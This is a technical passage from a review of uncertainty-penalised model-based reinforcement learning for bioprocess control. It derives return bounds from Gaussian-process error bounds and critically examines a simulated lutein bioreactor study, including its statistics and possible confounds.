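Suppose a real culture grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, a model predicts a factor of 1.6, and the return is the biomass after two steps. Starting from 1 g, the model predicts 2.56 g and the real culture reaches 2.25 g, a gap of 0.31 g. The model's error in the first step is 0.10 g, which would grow to 0.15 g by the end of the second step at the real growth rate. In the second step, the model starts from 1.6 g and predicts 2.56 g, but the real culture would grow from 1.6 g to 2.40 g, so the error is 0.16 g. The two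 contributions add up to the gap of 0.31 g.

To bound the gap in general, suppose that V is *L-Lipschitz*, which means that moving the state by a distance d changes V by at most L·d. Suppose also that the true next state, apart from random disturbances, lies within βσ(z) of the GP's mean prediction at every input z, for some multiplier β. Each one-step difference in V is then at most Lβσ(z), and so

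J_real(π) ≥ J_model(π) − γLβ Σₜ γᵗ E[σ(zₜ)]

The right side is the return from a simulation with the penalty κσ, where κ = γLβ. With several state variables, σ is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The inputs zₜ come from the model, so calculating the penalty during training doesn't require the plant.

This version simulates with the GP's mean prediction plus random disturbances. Mowbray and colleagues draw the next state from the posterior instead. The draw and the true next state can each lie up to βσ from the mean, on opposite sides, so the safe multiplier for their simulation would be 2β.

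Suppose a six-step batch has no discounting, an extra 1 g/L of biomass at any step is worth at most 2 units of return (L = 2), and β = 3, so that κ = 6. A cautious feeding recipe has a predicted return of 20 and a standard deviation of 0.05 g/L at every step. A bolder one has a predicted return of 24 and a standard deviation of 0.2 g/L at every step. Over six steps, the penalties are 6 × 6 × 0.05 = 1.8 and 6 × 6 × 0.2 = 7.2, so the guaranteed returns are 18.2 and 16.8. The cautious recipe has the higher guarantee, although the bolder one may well be better on the plant.

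Yu and colleagues also compare the trained policy with every alternative. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of σ along the trajectories of π in the model. If π̂ has the highest penalised return, then for every other policy π

J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2κU(π)

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the return of π by κU(π), and the penalty then subtracts κU(π) again. The policy that produced the data is a natural comparison, since σ should be small along its path. If the cautious recipe is the plant's existing one and returns 20 on the real process, the trained policy will return at least 20 − 3.6 = 16.4. The theorem limits how much the plant can lose by switching but does not guarantee a gain. It also assumes that training finds the best policy under the penalised reward, which may not happen when the policy is a neural network.

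### Standard deviation or variance

This derivation leads to a penalty on the standard deviation. The 2021 method penalises the variance, and its benefit is presented as a hypothesis, without a bound of this kind. With κ = 6 and a variance weight ζ = 30, the two penalties compare as follows.

| Standard deviation σ | Penalty the bound requires, 6σ | Variance penalty, 30σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
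| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 7.50 |
| 1.00 | 6.00 | 30.0 |

The penalties are equal where σ = κ/ζ. Below that point the variance penalty is too small to cover the possible loss, and above it the penalty is larger than the guarantee requires. Raising ζ moves the crossing point towards zero but increases the excess at high σ. The shortfall at low σ matters most for a well-trained policy, which operates mostly in that region.

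The shortfall has a limit, however. For any σ,

κσ ≤ ζσ² + κ²/(4ζ)

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square, (√ζ·σ − κ/(2√ζ))². In the example the shortfall is at most 36/120 = 0.3 per step, or 1.8 over six steps. Subtracting 1.8 from the variance-penalised return therefore gives a valid guarantee for every policy. Since the same 1.8 applies to all of them, training with the variance penalty does maximise a guaranteed return, but a less informative one. At σ = 1 it is lower by 24.3 per step than the guarantee from the standard deviation.

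The bioreactor study's weight of 300 applies when each state variable is measured in units of its spread in the data. The paper gives no L or β, so suppose for illustration that L = 5 and β = 3 for a single state variable. Then κ = 15, and the penalties are equal at a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest shortfall is 225/1200, or about 0.19 per step, which adds up to 1.1 over six steps, compared with a return of about 15. With L = 15, the total would be nine times as large, about 10, and the guarantee would be nearly worthless. A larger ζ reduces the shortfall, which helps justify the 2021 paper's advice to use large weights.

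Whichever form the penalty takes, it has to be large enough for the guarantee to hold. If κ is 3 instead of 6, the penalised returns of the two feeding recipes become 19.1 and 20.4, and training selects the bolder recipe, whose real return could be as low as 16.8. Raising κ above 6 keeps the guarantee valid but lowers the return it guarantees. L and the true error are usually unknown, so Yu and colleagues let the user choose the weight, and advise a larger one if the user thinks the uncertainty estimate is too low.

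### How steeply value depends on the state

Yu and colleagues describe the Lipschitz assumption as "generally impossible to verify in our setting". V is the policy's return on the real plant, where the policy has not yet run, so any value for the Lipschitz constant L is a judgement about the process.

Constraints make L large. In the 2021 reward, exceeding a limit by one unit lowers the reward by ρ = 34, so L can be 34 near a limit even if the product is worth little. If a violation ends the batch, V drops suddenly at the limit, so no finite L exists. For example, if a plant shuts down at 90 °C, a prediction error of 0.1 °C has almost no effect at 80 °C but is enough to lose the whole batch at 89.95 °C.

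Instability also raises L. If a process magnifies errors by 10% per step, an error made in the first step is 1.6 times as large by the sixth step and 107 times as large by the fiftieth. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that in an analysis based on Lipschitz constants, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Using a separate L for each time step would reduce the penalty. For the culture that grows by half at each of six steps, applying the first step's multiplier of 7.6 to every step gives a total weight of 45.6, whereas the actual multipliers add up to 20.8. If σ is the same at every step, the correct penalty is therefore less than half as large, and most of it falls on the early steps.

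Other derivations avoid L. Yu and colleagues prefer to assume only that the reward has a maximum, r_max, which limits V to r_max/(1 − γ). They then measure the model's error by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the plant assign to any event. But if the model and the plant are both deterministic, this distance is at its maximum whenever their predictions differ, so a tiny error counts as much as a huge one.

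Random disturbances soften this. If the model and the plant both add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the next state, and their means differ by much less than s, the two distributions overlap almost completely and the average of any bounded V is nearly the same. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, use this to bound the gap between J_real and J_model for a batch of T steps by the sum of σ along the trajectory times

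R_max·T·β/s

where R_max is the largest reward per step. Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise for the same reason. The bound again uses σ and not σ², and V no longer has to be smooth.

This weight becomes very large, though, when the process has little randomness. With six steps, a maximum reward of 1, β = 3 and s = 0.1, it is 180. A standard deviation σ of 0.05 at every step then gives a penalty of 54, but a batch can earn at most 6. The bound is informative only if σ is far smaller than the process's own randomness.

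Another option is to measure uncertainty about the return directly. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise the spread of value estimates across models. They argue that disagreement about the next state can be a poor guide to overestimation of value, because predictions may be uncertain for a quantity that has no effect on the product, or only slightly uncertain for one that decides whether the batch fails. Their penalty does not include L, but the value estimates have to be accurate enough to reveal the problem.

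### Whether the process fits the kernel

The other assumption was that the true function lies within βσ of the GP's mean. If the GP's prior is right, the true value at any single input has a 95% probability of lying within about two standard deviations of the mean. The return bound requires an interval that holds at all inputs at once, and for a real process, which is not a random draw from a GP.

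The usual condition concerns the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), the set of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred on different inputs, including limits of such sums. A function f(z) = Σᵢ aᵢk(z, zᵢ) has the norm

‖f‖ₖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ))

which is large for functions that are big or that change quickly compared with the kernel's length scale. The condition is that the true function has a norm of at most B, and that the user knows B.

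Under this condition, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the function lies within βσ of the mean at all inputs, and continues to do so as data arrive, if

β = B + R√(2(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here R measures the size of the noise, and I is the *maximum information gain*, the most information about the function that the given number of measurements could provide. This gain grows slowly with the number of measurements for smooth kernels and faster for rough ones.

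*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger, 2009) proved an earlier bound of this type. As Chowdhury and Gopalan restate it, the multiplier after t measurements is √(2B² + 300·I·ln³(t/δ)). With B = 1, R = 1, I = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the later formula gives β = 6.3 and the earlier one gives about 1,150. A reactor penalty based on the earlier figure would rule out almost every recipe, including past ones.

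The 2017 result also relaxes an assumption in the 2021 paper, which treats its data points as independent. Measurements from a batch are not independent, since each state follows from the one before. Chowdhury and Gopalan allow each input to depend on all earlier measurements, provided that, given that history, the new noise averages zero and is not too large.

The condition fails when the real process has a jump. Every function in the RKHS of a squared exponential or Matérn kernel is continuous, so none can represent a reaction that ignites at a threshold temperature. Near the threshold, the GP averages the two outcomes, and its σ can be small if there is enough data nearby. Fang and colleagues describe the same failure in other regression models, where averaging incompatible outcomes produces a next state that the real system would never reach. They address this with a model that can represent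 several separate outcomes for the same input.

The norm bound B is hard to set for a continuous process. No finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow spike between the data points, and a function with such a spike has a large norm, so B has to come from knowledge of the process. Vignola and colleagues use a physical simulator or an earlier data set as the GP's prior mean, so that B has to cover only the difference between the prior mean and the plant. An engineer may find it easier to judge how far a growth model could be wrong than to judge the norm of an unknown growth function.

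If B is correct, the guarantee holds even far from the data, where σ levels off, because a function with norm B cannot exceed B prior standard deviations, which also limits the error. But a B chosen from ordinary batches might be too small to allow for an overfed culture dying, which would be a much larger deviation than the data suggest.

### Kernel settings fitted from data

The bounds assume the length scale is known, but in practice it is fitted. If the fitted value is too long, the penalty is too small away from the data, where it matters most.

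In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) start with a prior distribution over the length scales and use the data to find a range that contains the true ones with high probability. They keep the mean prediction from the fitted length scale but take σ from the shortest length scale in the range. If the fitted length scale in the one-point GP were 3 and the range ran from 0.3 to 3, using the shortest would raise the variance at distance 1 from 0.11 to 1.00.

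They prove that this σ gives a valid bound after multiplication by

g·(β + 2‖y‖/σₙ)

where β is now the largest multiplier for any length scale in the range, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared measurements, and g² is the ratio of the longest to the shortest length scale (multiplied over all inputs). For the one-point GP, with a measurement of 2 and noise of 0.1, g is 3.2 and the second term in the bracket is 40. With β = 3 the multiplier is 136, which is too large to be useful. The authors acknowledge that their factor takes very high values. In their experiments they replace it with a fixed one, √2 in their formula, so the method they tested no longer has the proof behind it.

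Its results are still informative because the table gives the share of new measurements that fell outside the predicted band. If the errors were normally distributed and σ were correct, about 16% would fall outside a band of √2 standard deviations.

| Data set and number of training points | σ from the fitted settings | σ from the shortest plausible length scales |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 19% |
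| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 35% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 4% | 1% |
| Robot arm, 850 | 98% | 8% |
| Robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | 1% |

Measurement noise may explain some of the misses, because the test compared noisy measurements with a band meant for the underlying function, but the differences between the columns are still large. On the robot-arm data, the standard σ was almost useless as a bound even with 10,000 points, so more data of the same kind did not solve the problem. On the wine data, the standard σ band was already wider than necessary. The fully Bayesian approach, which averages over many plausible settings, helped less than using the shortest plausible settings. Its band missed 36% of the measurements on the smaller housing set and 76% on the smallest robot-arm set.

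The same substitution would be easy to make in a reward penalty. Capone and colleagues estimate that a prediction takes about twice as much computation as with a standard GP, because the mean and σ use different settings. The penalty would be larger between sparse batches, and the kernel family, such as squared exponential or Matérn, would still be an assumption. Capone and colleagues cite bounds for some wrongly chosen kernels, but point out that these bounds require limits on the error in the kernel and provide no systematic way to find those limits.

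### Unmeasured states

If sensors miss part of the state, the measurements don't determine the next state, so there is no exact function for the GP to learn. Two batches can have the same temperature, biomass and feed rate but different amounts of an unmeasured nutrient, so one grows while the other stalls. The GP treats the difference as noise and fits the average. After a hundred such batches, its latent σ is small because the average is well known, but the prediction for any one batch can be far off. The error also persists, since a batch short of nutrient at one step is probably short at the next.

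A partial remedy is to give the model recent history as well as the current measurements. Those measurements may not reveal the nutrient level, even though it affects how fast the biomass has grown over the past few hours. *POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to sequences of medical treatments, where a patient's present condition is not enough to predict their next condition. Its model receives the patient's full history and the proposed treatment, and the GP version subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from the reward. The guarantee again requires a bound on the model's error at every combination of history and treatment.

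On a remote-controlled race car with delays in its motors and position sensors, Vignola and colleagues fed the controller a window of the five latest measurements, 45 numbers in all. They used neural networks. A GP would work poorly with so many inputs, because data points that are close in a few dimensions are usually far apart in 45. For a squared exponential kernel with d inputs, the information gain in the formula for β grows like (ln N)ᵈ⁺¹ with the number of measurements N, so longer histories, which increase d, can raise β as well as σ. A longer window also doesn't help if past measurements contain no information about the hidden quantity, as with an impurity in one delivery of raw material.

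### Processes that change over time

A plant behaves differently after its catalysts lose activity, its heat exchangers foul or its suppliers change. A GP fitted to ten years of batches would have a small σ at the usual operating conditions even if the plant's behaviour changed last year, because σ does not depend on the age of the data.

Iten and colleagues extend the confidence bound to this case. If the GP uses data from batches m to n − 1 to predict batch n, then with high probability its error is at most

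βσ(z) + ξ Σₛ ‖fₛ₊₁ − fₛ‖ₖ

where the sum adds up how much the process has changed from batch to batch since batch m, measured by the RKHS norm. The coefficient ξ grows with the amount of data kept. In the corresponding bound on the return, the drift term is the same for every policy. A larger penalty on σ therefore cannot buy protection from drift. It keeps the policy near old data, which may describe a plant that no longer exists.

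Iten and colleagues analyse discarding old data as a remedy, either by emptying the data set at fixed intervals or by keeping only a window of recent batches. This raises σ, as it should, because nobody has checked the discarded conditions recently. A shorter window tracks changes faster but leaves less data for each fit, and the best length depends on the rate of change, which the user has to guess.

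The constant in the bound is too large for the bound to settle that choice. With a prior variance of 1, noise of 0.1, an information gain of 10 and 20 batches in memory, ξ is about 2,800, so a total drift of only 0.001 could add an error of 2.8 prior standard deviations. In experiments by Iten and colleagues, however, discarding old data helped. When they gradually halved the available torque of a simulated pendulum, the controllers that discarded old data recovered, while the one that kept all its data failed to adapt. When they reduced the throttle of a real model car over successive runs, only the controller with resets learned to park it again. These controllers reward uncertainty to encourage exploration, so the experiments test forgetting but not an uncertainty penalty.

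At a plant with seasonal changes, a three-month window would drop last winter's data just before they became useful again. Including the cooling-water temperature among the GP's inputs might remove the need to drop them.

### One input or all inputs

Practitioners rarely use the β from these theorems. They often choose two or three standard deviations instead, which would be reasonable for a prediction at one input fixed in advance, but policy training searches over many inputs.

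Suppose a controller compares 300 actions using the GP's lower bound for each, set three standard deviations below the mean, and each bound has a 0.135% chance of being too high. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one bound was too high would be 33%. Reducing that chance to 0.135% would require raising the multiplier on the standard deviation from 3 to about 4.4. Real errors at neighbouring actions are strongly correlated, so the effective number of independent comparisons is smaller, but a policy that runs for many steps makes many more comparisons.

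With an exactly correct prior, the bound for the selected action would remain valid despite the search, because the choice depends only on the data and the posterior probability already takes the data into account. But with an approximate kernel and fitted settings, the search tends to find actions whose lower bounds are too high, for the same reason that training without a penalty finds returns that are too high. The return bound also requires an interval that holds at every step of every trajectory the training might compare, which even a correct prior would not provide.

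Yu and colleagues therefore require their error estimate to hold for all states and actions, and Chowdhury and Gopalan's β meets this requirement if the kernel and B are right. In the case above, β was 6.3, about twice the customary three. The correction for searching is thus moderate, but the errors from a wrong length scale can be much larger, as in the robot-arm data.

### A bound relative to past operation

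Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, apply the argument to a method called HOFLON-sGP, which has no process model. It fits a sparse GP, an approximation that can handle large data sets, to the returns recorded in past reactor start-ups. The GP predicts Q(s, a), the average discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the plant's historical practice afterwards. At each step the controller chooses the action with the highest

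μ(s, a) − κσ(s, a) − δ(s, a)

where δ is a small penalty on changing the controls abruptly. Because the GP predicts the return itself, σ is already in units of return and the argument needs no Lipschitz constant.

In what they label Remark 1, Chan and colleagues assume that Q lies within κσ of μ at every state the new controller visits, both for the action it chooses and for those that historical practice would choose. Let π(s) be the chosen action and a any other. Then

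Q(s, π(s)) ≥ μ(s, π(s)) − κσ(s, π(s)) − δ(s, π(s))

≥ μ(s, a) − κσ(s, a) − δ(s, a)

≥ Q(s, a) − 2κσ(s, a) − δ(s, a)

The first line uses the lower confidence bound and the fact that δ is never negative. The second holds because π(s) has the highest score, and the third uses the upper confidence bound for a. Averaging over the historical actions and adding up the possible losses over time gives

V_new ≥ V_hist − E[2κσ + δ]/(1 − γ)

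where V_new and V_hist are the returns of the new controller and of historical practice from the same starting state. The average E is over states that the new controller visits and actions that historical practice would take there.

The bound depends on σ only at the historical actions, where σ should be low. But σ is evaluated in the states the new controller visits. If the controller takes the reactor to a state the plant has never reached, σ is high there even for the historical action, and the bound becomes weak.

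The remark's guarantee is fairly weak in any case. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, κ = 3 and σ = 4.3, the median on held-out start-ups, it allows a loss of 2 × 3 × 4.3/0.1, or 258 units, before counting δ. At one start-up state in the study, the predictions of the older method's tree-based model differed by only 247 units across all possible actions. The guarantee therefore rules out a disastrous loss but allows one as large as the difference between the best and worst predicted actions at that state.

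Chan and colleagues call the remark a heuristic justification, not a performance guarantee for their controller. They point out that κ = 3 gives 99.87% confidence at one fixed action, but their solver evaluates several hundred actions and picks the one with the best score. The assumption is hardest to satisfy at the action the solver picks.

The remark also treats historical practice as a fixed rule that depends only on the measured state. The recorded start-ups used proportional-integral controllers, which respond to accumulated past error as well as present error, and their settings differed from run to run, so the same measured state could lead to different actions. Finally, the recorded returns include rewards only up to the end of each run, although the theory assumes that rewards continue. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 22 steps ahead has less than a tenth of the weight of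 an immediate one, so the missing rewards mainly affect returns towards the end of the 200-step runs.

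## A simulated bioreactor test of the reward penalty

Mowbray and colleagues tested their method on a simulated culture of microalgae that makes lutein, a yellow pigment sold as a food colouring and dietary supplement. One of their two stated questions was whether including the GP's variance in the reward lowers the risk of deploying a policy on the real process. Their "real process" is also a simulation, a set of equations with random parameters. These equations generated the data for the GP and later took the place of a physical reactor.

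### The process and its limits

The state consists of the concentrations of biomass, nitrate (the cells' nutrient) and lutein. Once a day for six days, the controller sets the nitrate feed, between 0.1 and 100 mg per hour, and the light intensity, between 100 and 1,000 µmol per square metre per second. Between these decisions the culture follows

d(biomass)/dt = g · biomass · nitrate/(nitrate + K) − d · biomass

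d(nitrate)/dt = feed − Y · g · biomass · nitrate/(nitrate + K)

d(lutein)/dt = q · biomass · nitrate/(nitrate + K′) − c · lutein · biomass

The growth rate g and the lutein production rate q rise with light intensity up to a point and then fall, because too much light inhibits the cells. Y is the nitrate consumed per gram of new biomass, d and c are rates of decay and consumption, and K and K′ set how much nitrate the cells need.

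Six parameters, including the maximum growth rate and Y, each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2.5% of their average, so about 95% of draws fall within 5% of it. The starting concentrations of biomass and nitrate vary by about 1%. The authors describe 5% as a common lower bound on the uncertainty in such processes.

Each batch must satisfy three constraints. Biomass, which counts as a by-product here, must not exceed 2.6 g/L, and its lutein content must not exceed 1.67 mg/g. Nitrate must stay above a minimum that protects growth. This minimum is apparently 150 mg/L, but the nitrate constraint as printed has a sign error that would make it impossible to violate.

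The reward is 4 units per mg/L of lutein at the end of the batch, minus 0.001 units per mg/L of leftover nitrate and a penalty for day-to-day changes in the controls. The constraints limit final lutein to 1.67 × 2.6 = 4.34 mg/L, so a batch that satisfies them can return at most about 17.4. The highest returns lie where two limits meet, and a controller that ignores uncertainty will drive the process directly there.

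### The data and the model

The data came from 32 simulated batches, each with a different control sequence. These control sequences came from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over a region, and were scaled to the full range of feed and light. Each batch had six steps, giving 192 rows of data for GPs with five inputs.

To check the GPs, the authors left out one batch at a time, fitted the model to the other 31 and predicted the missing batch from its starting state and control sequence. The average error was 2.5% for biomass, 4.3% for nitrate and 2.2% for lutein. The errors cover whole batches, where each prediction is an input to the next, so they are a harder test than one-step errors. Some of the error is unavoidable because even a perfect model could not predict the random parameters of an unseen batch.

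The check used only the GP's mean prediction. The penalty and the back-offs both depend on the variance, but the check did not measure its calibration, for example by counting how many held-out values fell inside the GP's 95% intervals.

Training used the penalised reward and the weights described earlier. With these weights, the uncertainty penalty can be large. If the GP's standard deviation were 2% of each variable's spread in the data, the penalty would total 2.2 over three variables and six steps. At 5% it would be 13.5, almost as much as the batch earns. The reported returns exclude penalties, so we can't tell from them how much uncertainty the final policy accepted.

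### Results on the model and on the process

The trained policy was run 500 times on the GP model and 500 times on the simulated process, where it was also compared with two standard methods.

| Controller and test | Model behind the controller | Batches with no violation | Return (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised policy, on the GP model | GP from 32 batches | 100% | 15.29 ± 0.11 |
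| Penalised policy, on the process | GP from 32 batches | 100% | 15.23 ± 0.096 |
| Dynamic optimisation, on the process (four plans) | Exact equations, average parameters | 4.8% to 6.8% | 16.61 to 16.68 ± 0.25 |
| Nonlinear model predictive control, on the process | Exact equations, average parameters | 14.8% | 11.58 ± 4.07 |

The policy performed almost the same on the process as on the GP model. For biomass and nitrate, the spread of outcomes relative to the limits was nearly identical. For the ratio of lutein to biomass, the averages differed slightly, but the range that held 99% of the process outcomes lay inside the range the GP had predicted.

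The authors suggest that the 0.06 gap in return may come from the finite number of runs or from a small mismatch. The number of runs can't explain it, because with 500 runs on each side the standard error of the difference is only about 0.007. The model overestimated the return, as one would expect after training the policy on it, but only by 0.4%.

That is smaller than the 2.2% error in lutein on held-out batches. The two figures are hard to compare, though, so the difference may not mean that the policy had found a region where the GP was unusually accurate. Random variation averages out over 500 runs but not in a single held-out batch. The held-out batches also included extreme recipes at the edge of the data, where a GP is weakest, and a policy might avoid those simply because they produce little lutein.

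### Why the standard methods broke the constraints

Dynamic optimisation calculates a full control sequence before the batch starts and, unlike predictive control, never revises it. Both methods used the exact process equations with every parameter at its average, whereas the policy's only information about the process came from 32 batches. Neither method allowed for variation in the parameters or left any margin at the limits.

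A plan without a margin puts the average batch on a limit, so random variation takes about half of all batches over it. If a plan touches the limits at four points and the deviations there are independent, only one batch in sixteen, or 6%, stays within all of them. The four plans from dynamic optimisation kept about that share of batches within all their limits. Their returns were 9% higher than the policy's, and the authors attribute the difference mainly to the policy's distance from the limits.

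Predictive control also often had no control sequence that satisfied the constraints once a batch had drifted over a limit, so the software instead solved a substitute problem that tried to reduce the violation. According to the paper, these failures are the main reason for the low return. The controls also swung widely from day to day, which the reward penalizes directly. With the printed weights, a single change of 5 mg per hour in the nitrate feed lowers the reward by 4 units, the same amount that 1 mg/L of lutein adds.

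Mowbray and colleagues state that the benchmark is "not reflective of the existing state-of-the-art optimization methods", and cite stochastic predictive control, which accounts for model uncertainty, as one such method. They expect their method to be competitive with it but did not run the comparison. The controller in *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes*, designed for a similar bioreactor, would have been a natural candidate. A simpler comparison would have been to keep the exact equations and plan for a biomass limit of, say, 2.5 g/L instead of 2.6. The published results show that ignoring uncertainty causes problems near a limit, which supports using some margin but not necessarily this method.

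### What 500 clean runs can establish

The policy was supposed to fail in at most 0.1% of batches. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 500 gives p = 0.6%, so the test rules out failure rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

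| True failure rate | Chance of 500 clean runs | Chance of 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the target) | 61% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 8% | less than 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.7% | less than 0.001% |

A policy that failed twice as often as permitted would therefore have passed this test more than a third of the time.

The paper calculates a lower bound on the probability that a batch satisfies all constraints, using the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a count. It reports a bound of 1.0 for the policy on both the model and the process. This must be rounded, because no finite number of runs can give a bound of exactly 1. At 95% confidence, 500 runs without a violation give a bound of 0.994. The paper does not state its confidence level, but the bounds it reports for dynamic optimisation match a level of about 98%, at which the policy's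 bound would be 0.992. Both bounds are below the target of 0.999.

The formula printed in the appendix swaps the two tails of the distribution, which hides this shortfall. At 95% confidence, it would turn 500 clean runs into a bound of 0.9999, which appears to meet the target. For the first plan from dynamic optimisation, where 5.6% of batches were clean, it would give a lower bound of about 7%, which is above the observed rate. The paper reports 3.6%, so the actual calculation evidently used the correct tail. Petsagkourakis and colleagues print the same incorrect formula, but *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* states the theorem correctly.

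More runs would take little compute, since each one only requires solving three equations over six days of simulated time. They would narrow the uncertainty about this policy's performance on this simulated process. But they wouldn't show how much the result depends on which 32 batches were in the data or on the random numbers used in training, because every run used the same trained policy.

### Four possible explanations

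The model and process matched closely, as they should if the uncertainty penalty is effective. But every reported run of the method used the same penalty weight, and none used ζ = 0. At least three other features of the study could have produced the same match.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers got similar improvements from safety margins, or back-offs, with no penalty on uncertainty. Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained policies for a bioreactor that makes a blue pigment. When they trained on known equations with random parameters, back-offs raised the share of clean batches from 51% to 100% of 1,000 runs, and the final product concentration fell only from 0.167 to 0.163. When they trained on a GP fitted to eight simulated batches, the share rose from 24% to 97%, against a target of 95%, and the product concentration fell from 0.171 to 0.153. The second case resembles the lutein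 study in its method and in losing about a tenth of the product. Since back-offs worked this well with eight batches of data, they could plausibly account for all 500 clean runs in the lutein study, which used 32.

The penalty matters when a policy would otherwise move into regions without data, and a Sobol design over the full range of both controls leaves few such regions. The data also came from the same equations, with the same random parameters, as the final test, so the only mismatch was the error that remained after fitting 192 rows. The test included nothing like a contaminated culture, a new strain of algae or an ageing lamp. Plant records usually cluster around a few recipes, and an unpenalised policy trained on them would have far more room to exploit the model's errors.

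**Feedback.** Mowbray and colleagues believe their method beat predictive control both because it responds to uncertainty as the batch unfolds and because the GP describes the uncertainty well, but they leave the question to future work. Their plot of the controls suggests that feedback did little. Across the 500 runs, the policy chose almost the same feed and light every time, and the band of one standard deviation is too narrow to see. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the policy was close to a fixed recipe, like the plans from dynamic optimisation but further from the limits. Small corrections to the light might be invisible at the scale of the plot, and the penalty for changing the feed discourages larger corrections.

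The paper's main evidence that feedback helped is the smaller spread in the policy's returns, 0.096 against about 0.25 for dynamic optimisation. But a recipe can also have a small spread because it operates where lutein production is less sensitive to the random parameters. The uncertainty penalty might favour such a recipe, or it might not affect the choice.

### An experiment that would separate them

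The easiest check, which requires no new training, would be to record the policy's average control sequence and replay it without feedback on 3,000 simulated batches. If the failure rate and the spread of returns stayed the same, that would rule out feedback as an explanation.

To isolate the penalty's effect, one would train policies with ζ at 0, 3, 30, 300 and 3,000, each with and without back-offs. The back-offs would need retuning for each ζ, because otherwise the unpenalised policies would use margins chosen for a policy that stays where the model is fairly certain. Each combination would need perhaps ten training runs with different random seeds, since reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from the same settings.

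The data and the test process should vary too. The GP could be trained on all 32 original batches or only on those without strong light, which would remove data from a region the policy is likely to favour. The test process could follow the original equations or a version in which strong light inhibits growth more than it did in the data. Under the original equations, a penalty that works as intended should make little difference with the complete data and a large difference without the strong-light batches. The changed process is a harder test because the penalty would help only if it kept the policy away from strong light, and with the complete data the GP's variance there would be low even though its predictions were wrong.

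The best measure would be the gap between a policy's return on the model and its return on the process. Violations are so rare that comparing them takes thousands of runs, but returns in this study vary so little that 500 runs each on the model and the process would be enough to detect a change of 0.02 in a given policy's gap. The average GP variance along each policy's path, calculated from the original data, would show whether the penalty had changed the policy.

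*Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* already defines its controller with and without a variance penalty, so the comparison fits easily into this line of work. The comparison should also include predictive control with the exact equations and tuned back-offs. If that controller matched the policy's safety at a higher return, the difference would measure how much return is lost by having to learn the process from data.

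### Updating the model after each batch

A deployed policy produces new data with every batch. Mowbray and colleagues hypothesise that the policy could keep improving if the operator updated the model between batches, but they did not test this. Tan and colleagues tested such updates on the simulated polymerisation reactor introduced earlier, but with predictive control instead of reinforcement learning.

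That simulation has ten state variables and three controls: the monomer feed and the temperatures of the water entering two cooling loops. The reactor must stay within 2 °C of its setpoint, here 90 °C, and the temperature it would reach if all cooling failed must not exceed 109 °C. The controller acts every 50 seconds, so a two-hour batch has 144 steps. The authors started with one batch of data and refitted the GPs, including their length scales, after each further batch. They ran ten batches in sequence and repeated the sequence 20 times with different measurement noise.

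They tried two objectives. The first was to hold the temperature at 90 °C, which produced the fast improvement in tracking described earlier. The controller broke no constraints, with or without a safety margin for uncertainty. This objective already penalises uncertainty, as in the controller of Murray-Smith and Sbarbaro. The target is also in the middle of the permitted range, which alone may explain the lack of violations.

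The second objective, to make as much polymer as possible, included no such penalty. Without a margin, the first batch severely violated both temperature limits. Large violations continued in later batches, even though the data now contained examples of the control moves that had caused them. With a margin of 1.64 predicted standard deviations, which corresponds to a 95% chance of satisfying a limit at each step, none of the 20 first batches broke a constraint. Over the whole sequence, the average violation was ten to a hundred times smaller than without the margin.

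In the first batch, the margin kept the controller close to the conditions in the original data, and it made little polymer. As data accumulated, the controller moved towards the upper temperature limit, where the best recipe lies. By the eighth batch, the final mass of polymer was 17 times that of the original run and close to what a controller with the exact equations achieved.

The study measures the improvement through control performance and does not report the GP's prediction error for each batch. Predictions probably improved along the reactor's path, because control did, but the size of the improvement is unknown. The safety result is also uncertain, because twenty batches without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The 95% level applies to each of 144 steps separately, and in some cases the controller could accept a violation to improve its objective.

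Encouragingly for a penalised policy, caution based on a GP's variance can relax automatically. New data lower the variance near the current recipe, which reduces the penalty there and makes slightly bolder recipes worthwhile. However, the controller of Tan and colleagues had more freedom to expand than such a policy would have. Its margin applied only to quantities with a limit, and with the second objective the controller could enter uncertain conditions without penalty as long as the temperatures were likely to stay in range. The lutein study's penalty applies to uncertainty in every state variable at every step, even when that uncertainty threatens no constraint.

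With a high ζ, the policy may therefore never try a better but distant recipe, and repeating the current recipe hardly reduces the variance at the distant one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their method. It does not reward exploration, so the controller could settle on a mediocre recipe that no longer yields new information. An operator could lower ζ on a schedule or set aside occasional batches for planned experiments within the safety limits.

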